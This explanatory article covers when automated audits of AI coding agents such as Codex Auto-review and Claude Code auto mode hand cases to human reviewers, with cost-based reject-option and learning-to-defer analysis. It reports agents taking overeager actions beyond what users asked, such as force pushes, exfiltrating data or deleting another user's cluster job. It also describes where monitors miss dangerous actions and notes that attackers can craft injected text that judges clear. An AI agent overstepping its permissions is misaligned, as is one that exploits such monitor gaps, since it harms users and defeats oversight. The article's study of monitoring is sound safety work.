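# When automated audits of AI agents must be passed to human reviewers

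## How does the audit of an AI agent pass from software to a person?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that uses tools to run commands, change records or send messages. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a website may set off several hundred actions, such as reading files, editing code, running tests and downloading packages. The agent's trace is the record of its inputs, outputs and actions during the task. Hardly anyone has time to read whole traces or approve each action as it comes up, so the companies that build agents have handed most of the checking to other software. Such a check is called an automated audit. It takes an agent's proposed or completed actions as input and returns a verdict, usually to allow or block them.

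An automated audit can make a false pass, clearing conduct that someone should have stopped or reported, or raise a false alarm about acceptable conduct. Escalation passes a case from the automated audit to a human reviewer, so the rule that triggers it determines which errors a person has a chance to correct. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their escalation rules in some detail for their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code.

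### How software audits an agent

The simplest audit is a deterministic check, a fixed rule that gives the same verdict on the same record without calling a model. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) gives examples from its own rules. A command that lists proposed code changes runs without approval, and any request to the public text-sharing site pastebin.com fails. Such rules take little compute, but they match the form of an action, and much of what people want to forbid depends on its content or purpose. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An instruction like "never commit secrets" has no equivalent among the permission rules, because none of them inspects what a file contains. The study's automatic count found a matching control for 16.6% of the security instructions,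 and comparison with human labels suggested that this figure was too high.

A classifier can cover some of the remainder. In the systems below, the classifier is a language model that receives a proposed action with some context and decides only whether it may run. Because it decides before the action runs, a correct block prevents the harm. But it has to decide quickly and without knowing what the action will lead to.

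An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trace and returns a verdict, usually after the work is over, when it can report the outcome but not change it. Anthropic used a model this way in May and June 2026 on Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, with 0 for a reversible change to local files, 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for harm such as leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since a deletion could be accidental or something the user had ordered.

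### How people review an agent

When an action requires human approval, the agent stops until someone answers. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way for most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A person who reads the prompt carefully can prevent even the first harmful step, but waiting for an answer delays the work, and long runs of harmless prompts encourage people to answer carelessly. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts.

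In review after the action, a person inspects the result or the trace once the agent has done the work. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, agents run overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning. This suits work that a reviewer can still undo, such as edits to files under version control. Security staff also usually get involved after the action. At OpenAI, when a security tool reports something unusual, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team, so software both selects the case and writes the account that the team reads.

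Random sampling selects cases by chance, whatever the verdict, so unlike the other forms, it gives reviewers cases that the software cleared. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen actions that an audit cleared and find no false passes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared actions are false passes, provided that they would recognise one. Sampling is a weak safeguard against any particular accident, because reviewers who read one action in a hundred will miss about 99% of the false passes.

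### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. By default, it can read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands, but anything further needs the user's approval. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a second agent review these approval requests in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent approval prompts had become a security problem. Some users switched the sandbox off. Others wrote exceptions so broad that it restricted very little, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that begins with "python".

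When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, it files a request. A separate Codex agent receives the request with a shortened trace, which includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent can also run read-only checks to fill gaps in the context, but rarely does. It considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason. It can approve a nominally risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. If it denies the request, the main agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user.

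OpenAI illustrates the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal deployment. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so the reviewing agent cut interruptions by a factor of 240, close to the factor of roughly 200 that Trębacz and colleagues report overall. They call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox's configuration.

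Those three cases reached a person indirectly. The reviewing agent can only approve or deny a request, and a request reaches the user only after a denial, when the main agent has no acceptable alternative left. If the reviewing agent finds a request borderline but approves it, the request does not reach the user.

OpenAI measured both how often Auto-review hinders users and how often it stops something dangerous. For the first measurement, it took real requests from internal traffic in March 2026 that users had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This figure measures convenience and treats the users' approvals as correct, so if a tired user approved a dangerous command and Auto-review did too, the result would count in Auto-review's favour.

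For the second measure real traffic held too few dangerous actions, and OpenAI turned to existing and synthetic test cases. The figure of interest is recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewing agent denies:

- Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond the user's request by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible.
- It was 99.3% for actions that follow from prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. That figure covers remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside servers. With destructive deletions and data tampering included it drops to 90.2%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block.
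- On the hard version of a test set called MonitoringBench it was 96.1%, on the more generous criterion that the reviewing agent would reject at least one action in the trace.

The number of false passes among the 713 approvals can't be calculated from these figures, because OpenAI does not report how many of the 720 requests were dangerous. If ten had been overeager actions like those in the test set, Auto-review would be expected to approve about one. OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security, and the system does not review the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox.

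Another rule covers repeated denials. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex interrupts the turn (the stretch of work that follows a user's message) and warns the user after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews of that turn. The user can then pick one exact action from a list of recent denials and approve it for one retry. The retry goes back through Auto-review, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that class of denial.

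The April percentages now need some caution because they come from a reviewing agent that ran on GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for everyone who signs in through ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's August post, OpenAI had also just released a new version of Auto-review. The feature has stayed optional, and in early September OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, still advised users to begin most tasks in the mode where Codex asks a person.

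### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic, by contrast, made auto mode, its equivalent of Auto-review, the default for new Claude Code sessions on four subscription plans in August 2026. Its evidence included a study in which auto mode blocked more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in a check dated 12 November, lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, as does Anthropic's documentation of 24 November. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations with the configuration for US health-data law.

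Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, and the first match decides the outcome. Deterministic rules come first. An "allow" rule lets a matching action run, a "deny" rule blocks it, and an "ask" rule sends it to the user. Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits in the project folder, except for a few protected files and locations. The remaining actions, mostly shell commands and network operations, go to the classifier before they run.

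The classifier was originally designed to receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these omissions keep hostile text and the agent's justifications from influencing the verdict. But they also make it harder to trace where the agent got its information. If the agent deletes a job by name and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

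The verdict comes in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. The model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, only if the filter flags the action. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, a small collection of real overeager actions, and synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000 actions) | False passes, real overeager actions (52) | False passes, synthetic data theft (1,000) |
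|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 cases, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project. These numbers come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the default in November is Sonnet 5. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more context, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

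Whether a user can override a block depends on the rule behind it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes soft denials from hard ones. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as a force push. The user can lift one by describing the exact action, as in "force-push this branch", but a general request such as "clean up the repo" is not enough. A hard denial holds whatever the user says, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The built-in hard denial covers sending data to outside destinations, and organisations can add others. Hard denials are written in plain English and applied by a language model, so they block an action only if the model identifies it as covered. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deterministic "deny" rule, which takes effect before the model checks the action.

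When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and lets it try another approach. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list, but the agent keeps working in the meantime. Auto mode pauses and manual approval resumes only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in the session. Claude Code then prompts the user about the next such action, and approving it turns auto mode back on. Any allowed action resets the count of three, but the count of twenty continues through the session. Users cannot change either limit.

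Codex and Claude Code both have a threshold of three consecutive denials, but they respond differently when it is reached. Codex ends the turn and leaves the user to work out what to do with the stopped task. Claude Code asks the user to approve or reject a specific action. That difference disappears when no user is present. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that a scripted run would end at the limit because it has no one to ask. Under the November rules, a scripted run with no channel for permission requests continues without the blocked action.

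In the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier decided in auto mode whether to allow commands that delete critical locations, such as the user's home directory or the root of the file system. By November, Anthropic had passed these decisions to the user by default. Claude Code now prompts a user at the terminal and refuses the deletion if they don't answer within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and refuses such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. Outside the terminal, it refuses them without asking.

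### What repeated denial picks out

Apart from such special classes, the counters bring a person in. If errors were independent, which is an unrealistic assumption, the 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean that three consecutive harmless actions were all blocked about once in 16 million tries. A count of three therefore almost certainly has a persistent cause. The agent may be trying several versions of one forbidden step. Or the classifier may lack information about the organisation's systems and be blocking routine work, which Anthropic says is the usual explanation. The other Codex limit, ten denials in fifty reviews, is a denial rate of 20%, far above the rate of about 1% in OpenAI's snapshot.

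Both counters detect an agent that is stuck. They respond to missing evidence only when it makes the classifier too strict. When missing evidence makes a dangerous action look safe, the classifier approves the action, and approvals never add to the count. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when context about the environment is missing.

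Claude Code handles incomplete evidence differently from rule to rule. If a command would delete whatever a variable points to, and the conversation does not show what that is, the classifier blocks the command until the agent or the user spells out the path. If the classifier cannot tell whether a code repository is public, it does not block an action for that reason alone. Either default may be sensible, but neither brings in a person. Nor is a person brought in when the classifier produces no verdict, for example because its answer is unreadable. Claude Code then blocks the action without the usual notification. If the problem lies in the server's check, ten responses in a row without a verdict can end the turn.

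The two stages of Anthropic's classifier regularly disagree, and the counters don't record this either. In the table, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and both together missed 17%, so for roughly one overeager action in ten, the first stage raised a flag and the second withdrew it. The second stage's decision is final. Someone might reasonably want a person to review these disagreements, but that would be expensive because reviewers would also have to check the flags that the second stage withdraws on harmless actions, about 8 for every 100 such actions.

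The software may also ask someone other than the person the agent's action would affect. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode should block this, and its default rules list other people's jobs and shared infrastructure among the things to protect. But if it then asks a person, it asks the user who gave the vague instruction, and the job's owner has no part in the decision. That user can lift the block by naming a job precisely enough, even if it is the wrong job.

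### Mandatory and discretionary review

The prompt for critical deletions is an example of mandatory review, in which a person must review every case in a class, however confident the software is. An "ask" rule does the same for any class that a user or an organisation can describe as a command pattern. Anthropic notes that with such a rule for pushing code, every push brings up a prompt and the classifier cannot approve one on its own. Similarly, in OpenAI's Codex, the user must decide whether to let the agent operate other applications on their computer, even when Auto-review is on.

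Mandatory review works even when the software can't detect that a case is beyond its ability, but the software must still recognise which actions belong to the class that requires review. Anthropic warns that its check for critical deletions misses some commands, and that it covers only two deletion commands when other programs can delete the same files. Classes that depend on meaning, such as "anything that would harm a customer", are even harder to define as a pattern. Mandatory review also takes up people's attention whether or not an action needs it. A developer who pushes code thirty times a day gets thirty prompts that look the same, even if only one matters.

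Discretionary review is human review of a case chosen because the expected benefit justifies the effort. To choose well, someone has to estimate how likely the automated verdict is to be wrong, how much damage an error would do, and how likely a person is to correct it. Like discretionary review, the fallback after three denials picks out individual cases, but it involves no such estimate. It counts a blocked attempt to reword a commit message the same as a blocked attempt to wipe a database, and it ignores approvals. Under both companies' published rules, an action that the reviewing model barely approves runs without anyone being asked, just as a plainly harmless one does.

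## How uncertain must an automated audit be before a human review is worth its cost?

An optional human review costs money whether or not it changes the verdict, so it is worth having only if the software's likely mistake would cost more. Engineers faced the same trade-off decades ago with machines that read printed characters. A machine could name a doubtful character and risk being wrong, or reject it and give no answer. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to the different kinds of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the design with the lowest expected cost. Researchers now call the choice to give no answer the reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits its cost-based form to Chow's later paper from 1970.

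### The price of each choice

Suppose that an automated audit gives a probability p that an agent's action is a violation, meaning conduct that someone should stop or report. Let M be the cost of a false pass, F the cost of a false alarm and c the cost of a human review. Clearing the action costs pM on average, because the action is a violation with probability p. Condemning it costs (1 − p)F. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, review costs c and nothing more. Escalation is then the cheapest choice when

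min(pM, (1 − p)F) > c, or equivalently c/M < p < 1 − c/F.

A review that takes an engineer ten minutes at $120 an hour costs c = $20. If a false pass costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $200, a person should decide every case where the probability of a violation, p, is between 0.002 and 0.9. Even when the audit is 99% sure that an action is harmless, review is the cheapest option, because it costs $20, while clearing the action costs $100 on average and blocking it costs $198.

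If a false pass costs only $500, the lower bound rises to 0.04. Clearing the same action now has an expected cost of $5, so reviewing it would waste $15. No single confidence level can therefore determine when software should hand over a case. Two actions with the same p can need different treatment if one touches a live database and the other a test copy.

Auto-review and auto mode have no such middle range, and adding one would require an estimate of p and a rough price for each outcome. An organisation that has never estimated the cost of a leaked customer file may find setting these prices harder than building the classifier.

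Review is worth most when clearing and condemning have the same expected cost, which happens at p = F/(M + F). In the first example, p is then about 0.02 and either verdict costs about $196 on average. No case in that example would justify a review that costs more, such as a full day's investigation at $960. When both errors cost 1, the same calculation gives a maximum review cost of 0.5. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, expresses this limit as a requirement that rejection cost less than guessing at random.

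The cost of review also varies from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost for each input. An approval prompt that takes ten seconds to read costs about 33 cents at the same wage. With M at $10,000, the prompt is worth showing if the chance of a violation exceeds about one in 30,000 and the person reads it properly. When reviewers are scarce, c must also include the harm in other cases they leave unread.

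### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Reviewers approve some violations. Let m be the share of violations that a reviewer misses, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer raises no false alarms. Review then costs c + pmM, because a false pass does the same damage whether a person or a program let it through. Clearing the action with p = 0.01 and M = $10,000 without review costs $100 on average. With m = 0.2, review costs $40, of which $20 is the engineer's time and $20 is the expected damage from missed violations. Experiments have found people missing violations at rates as high as m = 0.864, and at that rate review costs $106.40, so the organisation would do better to clear the action without it.

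Because the reviewer makes mistakes, the lower bound of the range becomes c/((1 − m)M) and the upper bound becomes (F − c)/(F + mM).

| Share of violations the reviewer misses | Cost of review at p = 0.01 | Range of p in which review is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | 0.002 to 0.9 |
| 0.2 | $40.00 | 0.0025 to 0.082 |
| 0.864 | $106.40 | 0.0147 to 0.0204 |

The upper bound moves much further than the lower one. With m = 0.2, an action that has a 10% chance of being a violation costs an average of $180 to block and $220 to review, so the software should block it. A more suspicious action can therefore get less human attention, because a reviewer who misses one violation in five may let through a $10,000 mistake, while a false alarm costs only $200. Once m passes about 0.9, review is never the cheapest choice at these prices.

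If the reviewer also judges a share f of harmless actions to be harmful, review costs a further (1 − p)fF. At p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, that adds $9.90. Both of the reviewer's error rates must be measured on the cases that the rule sends to people. Rates measured on ordinary cases may be too low, since escalated cases are likely to be harder.

### Training software to know when people do better

A single value of m hides differences between kinds of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give an example in *Predict Responsibly* of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and often misses the form without pigment. Under the reject option, the model would refer possible cases of that form to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

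Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole system. Each training case includes the correct answer and a person's answer. When the model decides a case, its own error counts towards the training loss, and when it defers, the person's error counts instead. The ordinary reject option is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every input. In one simple version, Madras and colleagues keep an existing classifier and learn two cut-offs on its score. Cases that score between the cut-offs are deferred, as in Chow's range, but here the cut-offs depend on how well the person does.

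*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the optimal rule for cases where all errors cost the same. The software should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right on that input as the model's best answer. A fee for consulting the person counts against deferral. When error costs differ, review is worthwhile if its full cost for that kind of case, including the errors reviewers typically make, is lower than both pM and (1 − p)F.

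Mozannar and Sontag show that when a model is too simple to learn everything, the rule can work better if the model learns to classify and to defer at the same time. The alternative is to train the model to classify first, then train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two. In their example, the data fall into two groups, and the person classifies the larger group perfectly. A model trained separately on all the data fits neither group. A jointly trained model can leave the larger group to the person and specialise in the smaller one. Over 200 simulated data sets, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

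Another experiment used small photographs with about fifty crowdworkers' labels each, and simulated an average worker by drawing from those labels. The simulated worker was right on 95.2% of the images overall, 91.0% of the cats and 97.8% of the horses. The jointly trained system was right on 96.3% of the images, compared with 95.1% for separate training. Its model labeled 52% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right.

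Deferral can also change who suffers from the errors. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator. When separately trained confidence scores decided whether the classifier or the moderator judged each tweet, the gap rose to 0.449. An organisation therefore can't infer how a combined audit treats people by measuring its software and its reviewers separately.

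Most of the people in these experiments were simulated, and Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data. The results show that routing helps when a person's errors follow a pattern that software can learn, but they don't show whether the errors of people who review agents follow such a pattern. To find out, an organisation would need traces with the reviewers' verdicts and a trustworthy answer for each trace from another source. Otherwise, violations that reviewers miss would enter the training data as harmless actions.

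A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks, such as who owns a job on a shared computing cluster. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that it selects both the expert and the information the expert receives, with a fee for each. In an agent audit, the method might select whether to show the reviewer the last command, the whole trace or the result of an extra test.

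### Why the probability has to be right

All these rules depend on estimated probabilities. An evaluator is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that prove right. For example, about one in a hundred of the actions it clears with 99% confidence should turn out to be violations. Chow's 1970 analysis assumed that the probabilities were fully known, but in real problems they usually aren't, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate. It proposed separate thresholds for different classes as a partial remedy.

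In the first example, suppose that an LLM judge assigns p = 0.001 to a group of actions, 1% of which are violations. The rule clears them all at an average cost of $100 per action, when a perfect reviewer would have cost $20. If the judge instead assigns 0.01 to actions whose true rate is 0.001, the organisation spends $20 per action on reviews when clearing them would have cost an average of $10.

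An error in p, the audit's estimate of the probability of a violation, matters only if it moves a case across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a review cost of 0.2 and a cost of 1 for either kind of error. At those costs, a case is decided without review once the probability of one class exceeds 0.8, so estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. When the stakes are high, the lower threshold can be so close to zero that even small errors matter. If it is 0.002, the audit has to distinguish actions with a 0.001 probability of being violations from those with a 0.003 probability.

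LLM judges have been far less precise than that. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had models pick the better of two answers and estimate the chance that people would agree. On AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72.4% of the time, but its confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement by an average of 21.7 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave almost the same result. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the average gap was 37 points with the first method and 41 when it stated a number. These models are old now, but the results show that a judge's accuracy and calibration need separate tests.

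### Finding a threshold from labelled cases

*Trust or Escalate* describes how to use a judge whose probabilities are wrong. The method needs a confidence score that tends to be higher when the judge is right, and a set of cases that people have labelled. It uses these labels to find how high the score must be before the judge may decide alone.

Jung and colleagues call their confidence score Simulated Annotators. They collect past choices from several people, typically five choices from each of five people. The judge receives one person's choices in its prompt, followed by the new case, and predicts what that person would choose. The researchers then average the predicted probabilities across all five people. The answer with the highest average becomes the verdict, and that average becomes the confidence, which is low when the simulated people disagree.

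With this score, the average gap on AlpacaEval fell to 9.5 points for GPT-4-turbo and 7.5 for Mistral-7B. Imitating real people accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers replaced the example choices with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's gap still fell from 21.7 to 11.3 points. Most of the improvement on this data set therefore apparently came from averaging over several prompts that contained examples.

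The user then chooses a risk α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the cases that the judge decides. The user also chooses an error level δ, the acceptable chance that the procedure will pick a threshold whose true disagreement rate exceeds α. The procedure starts from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many labelled cases reach it and how often the judge disagrees with people on those cases. From these counts, it calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, at confidence 1 − δ. As long as the bound is at or below α, the procedure lowers the threshold a step and recalculates. The final threshold, λ, is the last one whose bound is at or below α. Below λ, the judge abstains, giving no verdict.

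With α and δ both at 0.1, suppose that 200 labelled cases reach a threshold. The judge may disagree with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%. Fifteen disagreements would leave more than a 10% chance of seeing so few if the true rate were 10%, and the procedure would stop. The margin between 7% and 10% covers the luck of the draw. Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of labelled cases,

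P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof treats the disagreements as a binomial count, like the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. Testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, lets the procedure try many of them without the large correction that multiple tests usually require. But this approach relies on the disagreement rate tending to rise as the threshold falls. If the score doesn't sort cases well, the procedure stops early and leaves the judge few cases to decide.

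To save money, Jung and colleagues arrange several judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judges every case first, GPT-3.5-turbo judges those on which Mistral-7B abstains, and GPT-4-turbo judges those still undecided. Each model gets an equal share of δ and its own threshold, which is based on the labelled cases that earlier models left undecided. "Escalate" in the paper's title refers to this handover between models. If GPT-4-turbo also abstains, the case gets no verdict, and a person would have to decide it.

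The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different random splits between labelled and test cases. The table compares the cascade with a simpler policy that accepts a GPT-4-turbo verdict whenever the model's stated confidence meets the target, such as 0.9 or higher for a 90% target. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system does not abstain.

| Task | Target agreement | Face value: coverage | Face value: runs that met the target | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: runs that met the target |
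|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 72.0% | 2.4% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The cascade met its targets about as often as it should with δ = 0.1, but it left between 37% and 57% of the cases undecided. An organisation that sent all of these to human reviewers would cut its reviewing by roughly half, far less than the 240-fold reduction in interruptions that Auto-review achieved in OpenAI's snapshot. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and Auto-review gives no such guarantee, but it suggests how much coverage an organisation might have to give up to get one.

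Simulated Annotators also raises the cost. On ChatArena, the cascade with five simulated people cost 2.85 times as much as getting a single GPT-4 verdict on every case. With one simulated person, it cost about two-thirds as much as the GPT-4 verdicts and still covered 60.9% of the cases.

The cases on which the system abstained were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 chatbot comparisons. When the system decided a case, an average of 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority, compared with 81.5% when it abstained. A single reviewer would therefore disagree with the majority on nearly one in five of the abstained cases. For these cases, c has to account for either that error rate or the wages of several reviewers.

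### When there are many possible answers

An audit may have to choose among many candidates rather than two verdicts, such as which of twenty steps in a trace caused a problem or which of ten policies the agent broke. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, argue that the method of Jung and colleagues becomes unreliable in such cases. The judge must divide its probability among all the candidates, so even the right answer may get a modest share, and a higher score no longer reliably means fewer disagreements.

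One way to test an uncertainty score is to compare pairs of thresholds and count how often the stricter one gives lower agreement with people. When the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty. A useless score would give about 50%.

The method, published in August 2026, has two stages. The first stage makes a shortlist. It records where the judge ranked the answer that people preferred in each labelled case, then picks a shortlist length k long enough to include the preferred answer with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 labelled cases and α = 0.1, k is the 900th smallest of the recorded ranks. This technique, called conformal prediction, works even if the judge's probabilities are badly wrong, though the shortlist will be long if the judge is poor.

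The second stage picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains. Its confidence is the gap between the best and second-best scores, and it sets its threshold in the same way as *Trust or Escalate*, with its own risk ε. The final answer agrees with people with probability at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), which is 81% if both risks are 0.1. This guarantee also assumes that a stricter threshold in the second stage doesn't make it more likely that the shortlist has missed the preferred answer. Li and colleagues checked this assumption in several configurations, and it held in all those they report.

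With ten candidates, the strongest judge tested, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people in only 54% to 60% of cases when it had to decide every case. The two-stage method covered 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the data set, and met the 81% target in at least 95% of runs. Without the shortlist, the same scoring covered 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in 72% to 79% of runs. A three-model cascade raised coverage on summaries to 81%.

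These results depend partly on how Li and colleagues built the test. The original data sets contain human comparisons between pairs of answers. When a question had too few answers, the researchers had other models write more in the style of an answer that people had not preferred, so that the new answers wouldn't outdo the favourite. They collected no new human judgments, so nobody checked whether people would still prefer the original favourite to the additions.

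If the second stage abstains, a human reviewer could start with the shortlist of the three most suspicious steps instead of reading the whole trace. Li and colleagues didn't test whether this would speed up review, or how often reviewers would overlook a cause outside the shortlist.

### Averages, changing conditions and mistaken majorities

Both guarantees apply to an average that weights every disagreement equally. If 100 of 10,000 actions are violations, a judge that clears every action agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. With enough labelled cases, that judge would satisfy a guarantee with α = 0.02 at full coverage without stopping any of the violations.

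An organisation could apply the guarantee only to the actions that the judge clears and set α to c/M, which is 0.002 in the first example. But strict limits require many labels. With δ = 0.1, showing that the violation rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,150 labelled cleared actions with no violations. The 500 labelled cases that Jung and colleagues used for most of their experiments could not establish a rate below about 0.46%, even if the judge made no mistakes. Even with an average rate of 0.2%, a small group of actions could each have a 5% chance of being violations. Chow's rule would send that group to a person if the audit could identify it.

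Alternatively, an organisation can limit the share of violations that the judge misses. To show with 90% confidence that the judge misses fewer than one in ten, the organisation needs at least 22 known violations, and the judge must catch them all. If 1% of actions are violations, reviewers would have to label about 2,200 actions to find 22 violations, and they would have to recognise each one. Ready-made test cases, like those OpenAI used for Auto-review, would save this work but create another problem.

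The guarantees hold only if the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this condition by setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. At the 85% target, coverage fell to 55.4%, but 91.0% of runs still met the target. This is encouraging for organisations that replace one agent with another, but all the questions came from the same platform, and nobody was trying to deceive the judge. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page has reason to look for wording that the judge will clear with high confidence, and earlier labelled cases cannot represent wording that the attacker has not yet tried. Li and colleagues say their limits may also loosen when topics or prompts change. Random sampling of cleared actions can reveal such a change, but only after some of the actions have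 run.

A judge's agreement with human labels can also overstate its accuracy, because the labels may be wrong. When several people labelled the same case, Jung and colleagues took the majority's choice as correct, and Li and colleagues used the answer that people preferred most often. That makes sense for deciding which of two summaries people like better, but whether an agent had permission to delete a database doesn't depend on what most annotators think. If the majority is right on 90% of the cases the judge decides, and the judge agrees with it on 90%, the judge could be right on as few as 80%. If most annotators overlook a certain kind of violation, the labels will record it as acceptable, and a judge that flags it will be scored as wrong.

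Both papers tested their methods on preferences between summaries or chatbot answers, not on agent traces. Li and colleagues say that other tasks, such as checking facts, may need different scoring and calibration. Simulated Annotators would also be awkward for traces because each simulated annotator needs several worked examples in the prompt. Five pairs of summaries fit easily, but five traces of several hundred actions each may not, and using excerpts instead could leave out the step that made an action a violation.

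## When is the evidence too incomplete for an automated verdict?

When an LLM judge puts the probability of a violation at 0.5, the trace may be complete but contain conflicting evidence, or it may lack the one line that would settle the question. A better judge might resolve the conflict but couldn't recover the missing line. Missing evidence can also make a judge too confident. If the trace leaves out the message in which a customer withdrew her consent, sharing her data looks routine, and the judge clears it.

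### Where evidence goes missing

Sometimes no system recorded the event. For example, an agent runs a script that deletes temporary files, and the trace contains the command but doesn't list the deleted files. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler example from tests of agents in software that changes during a task. A clinic moves an appointment after the agent has read the old location. The website's log can prove that the server sent the updated page, but only a separate record can prove that the page reached the model, and neither proves that the model understood it. If the page never reached the model, the agent may not be at fault for the wrong booking.

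In other cases the record exists but the evaluator doesn't receive it. Claude Code's classifier, for example, originally didn't receive tool output. Summaries can cause the same problem. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, safety gates rejected valid requests because their evidence summary omitted key facts.

The outcome may also be unknown when the audit runs. If an agent changes a database's settings on Monday and the backup that depends on them runs on Sunday, nobody can say on Tuesday whether the change will break the backup. The outcome is similarly unknown when a time limit stops a run halfway, which statisticians call censoring, because the agent might have finished correctly.

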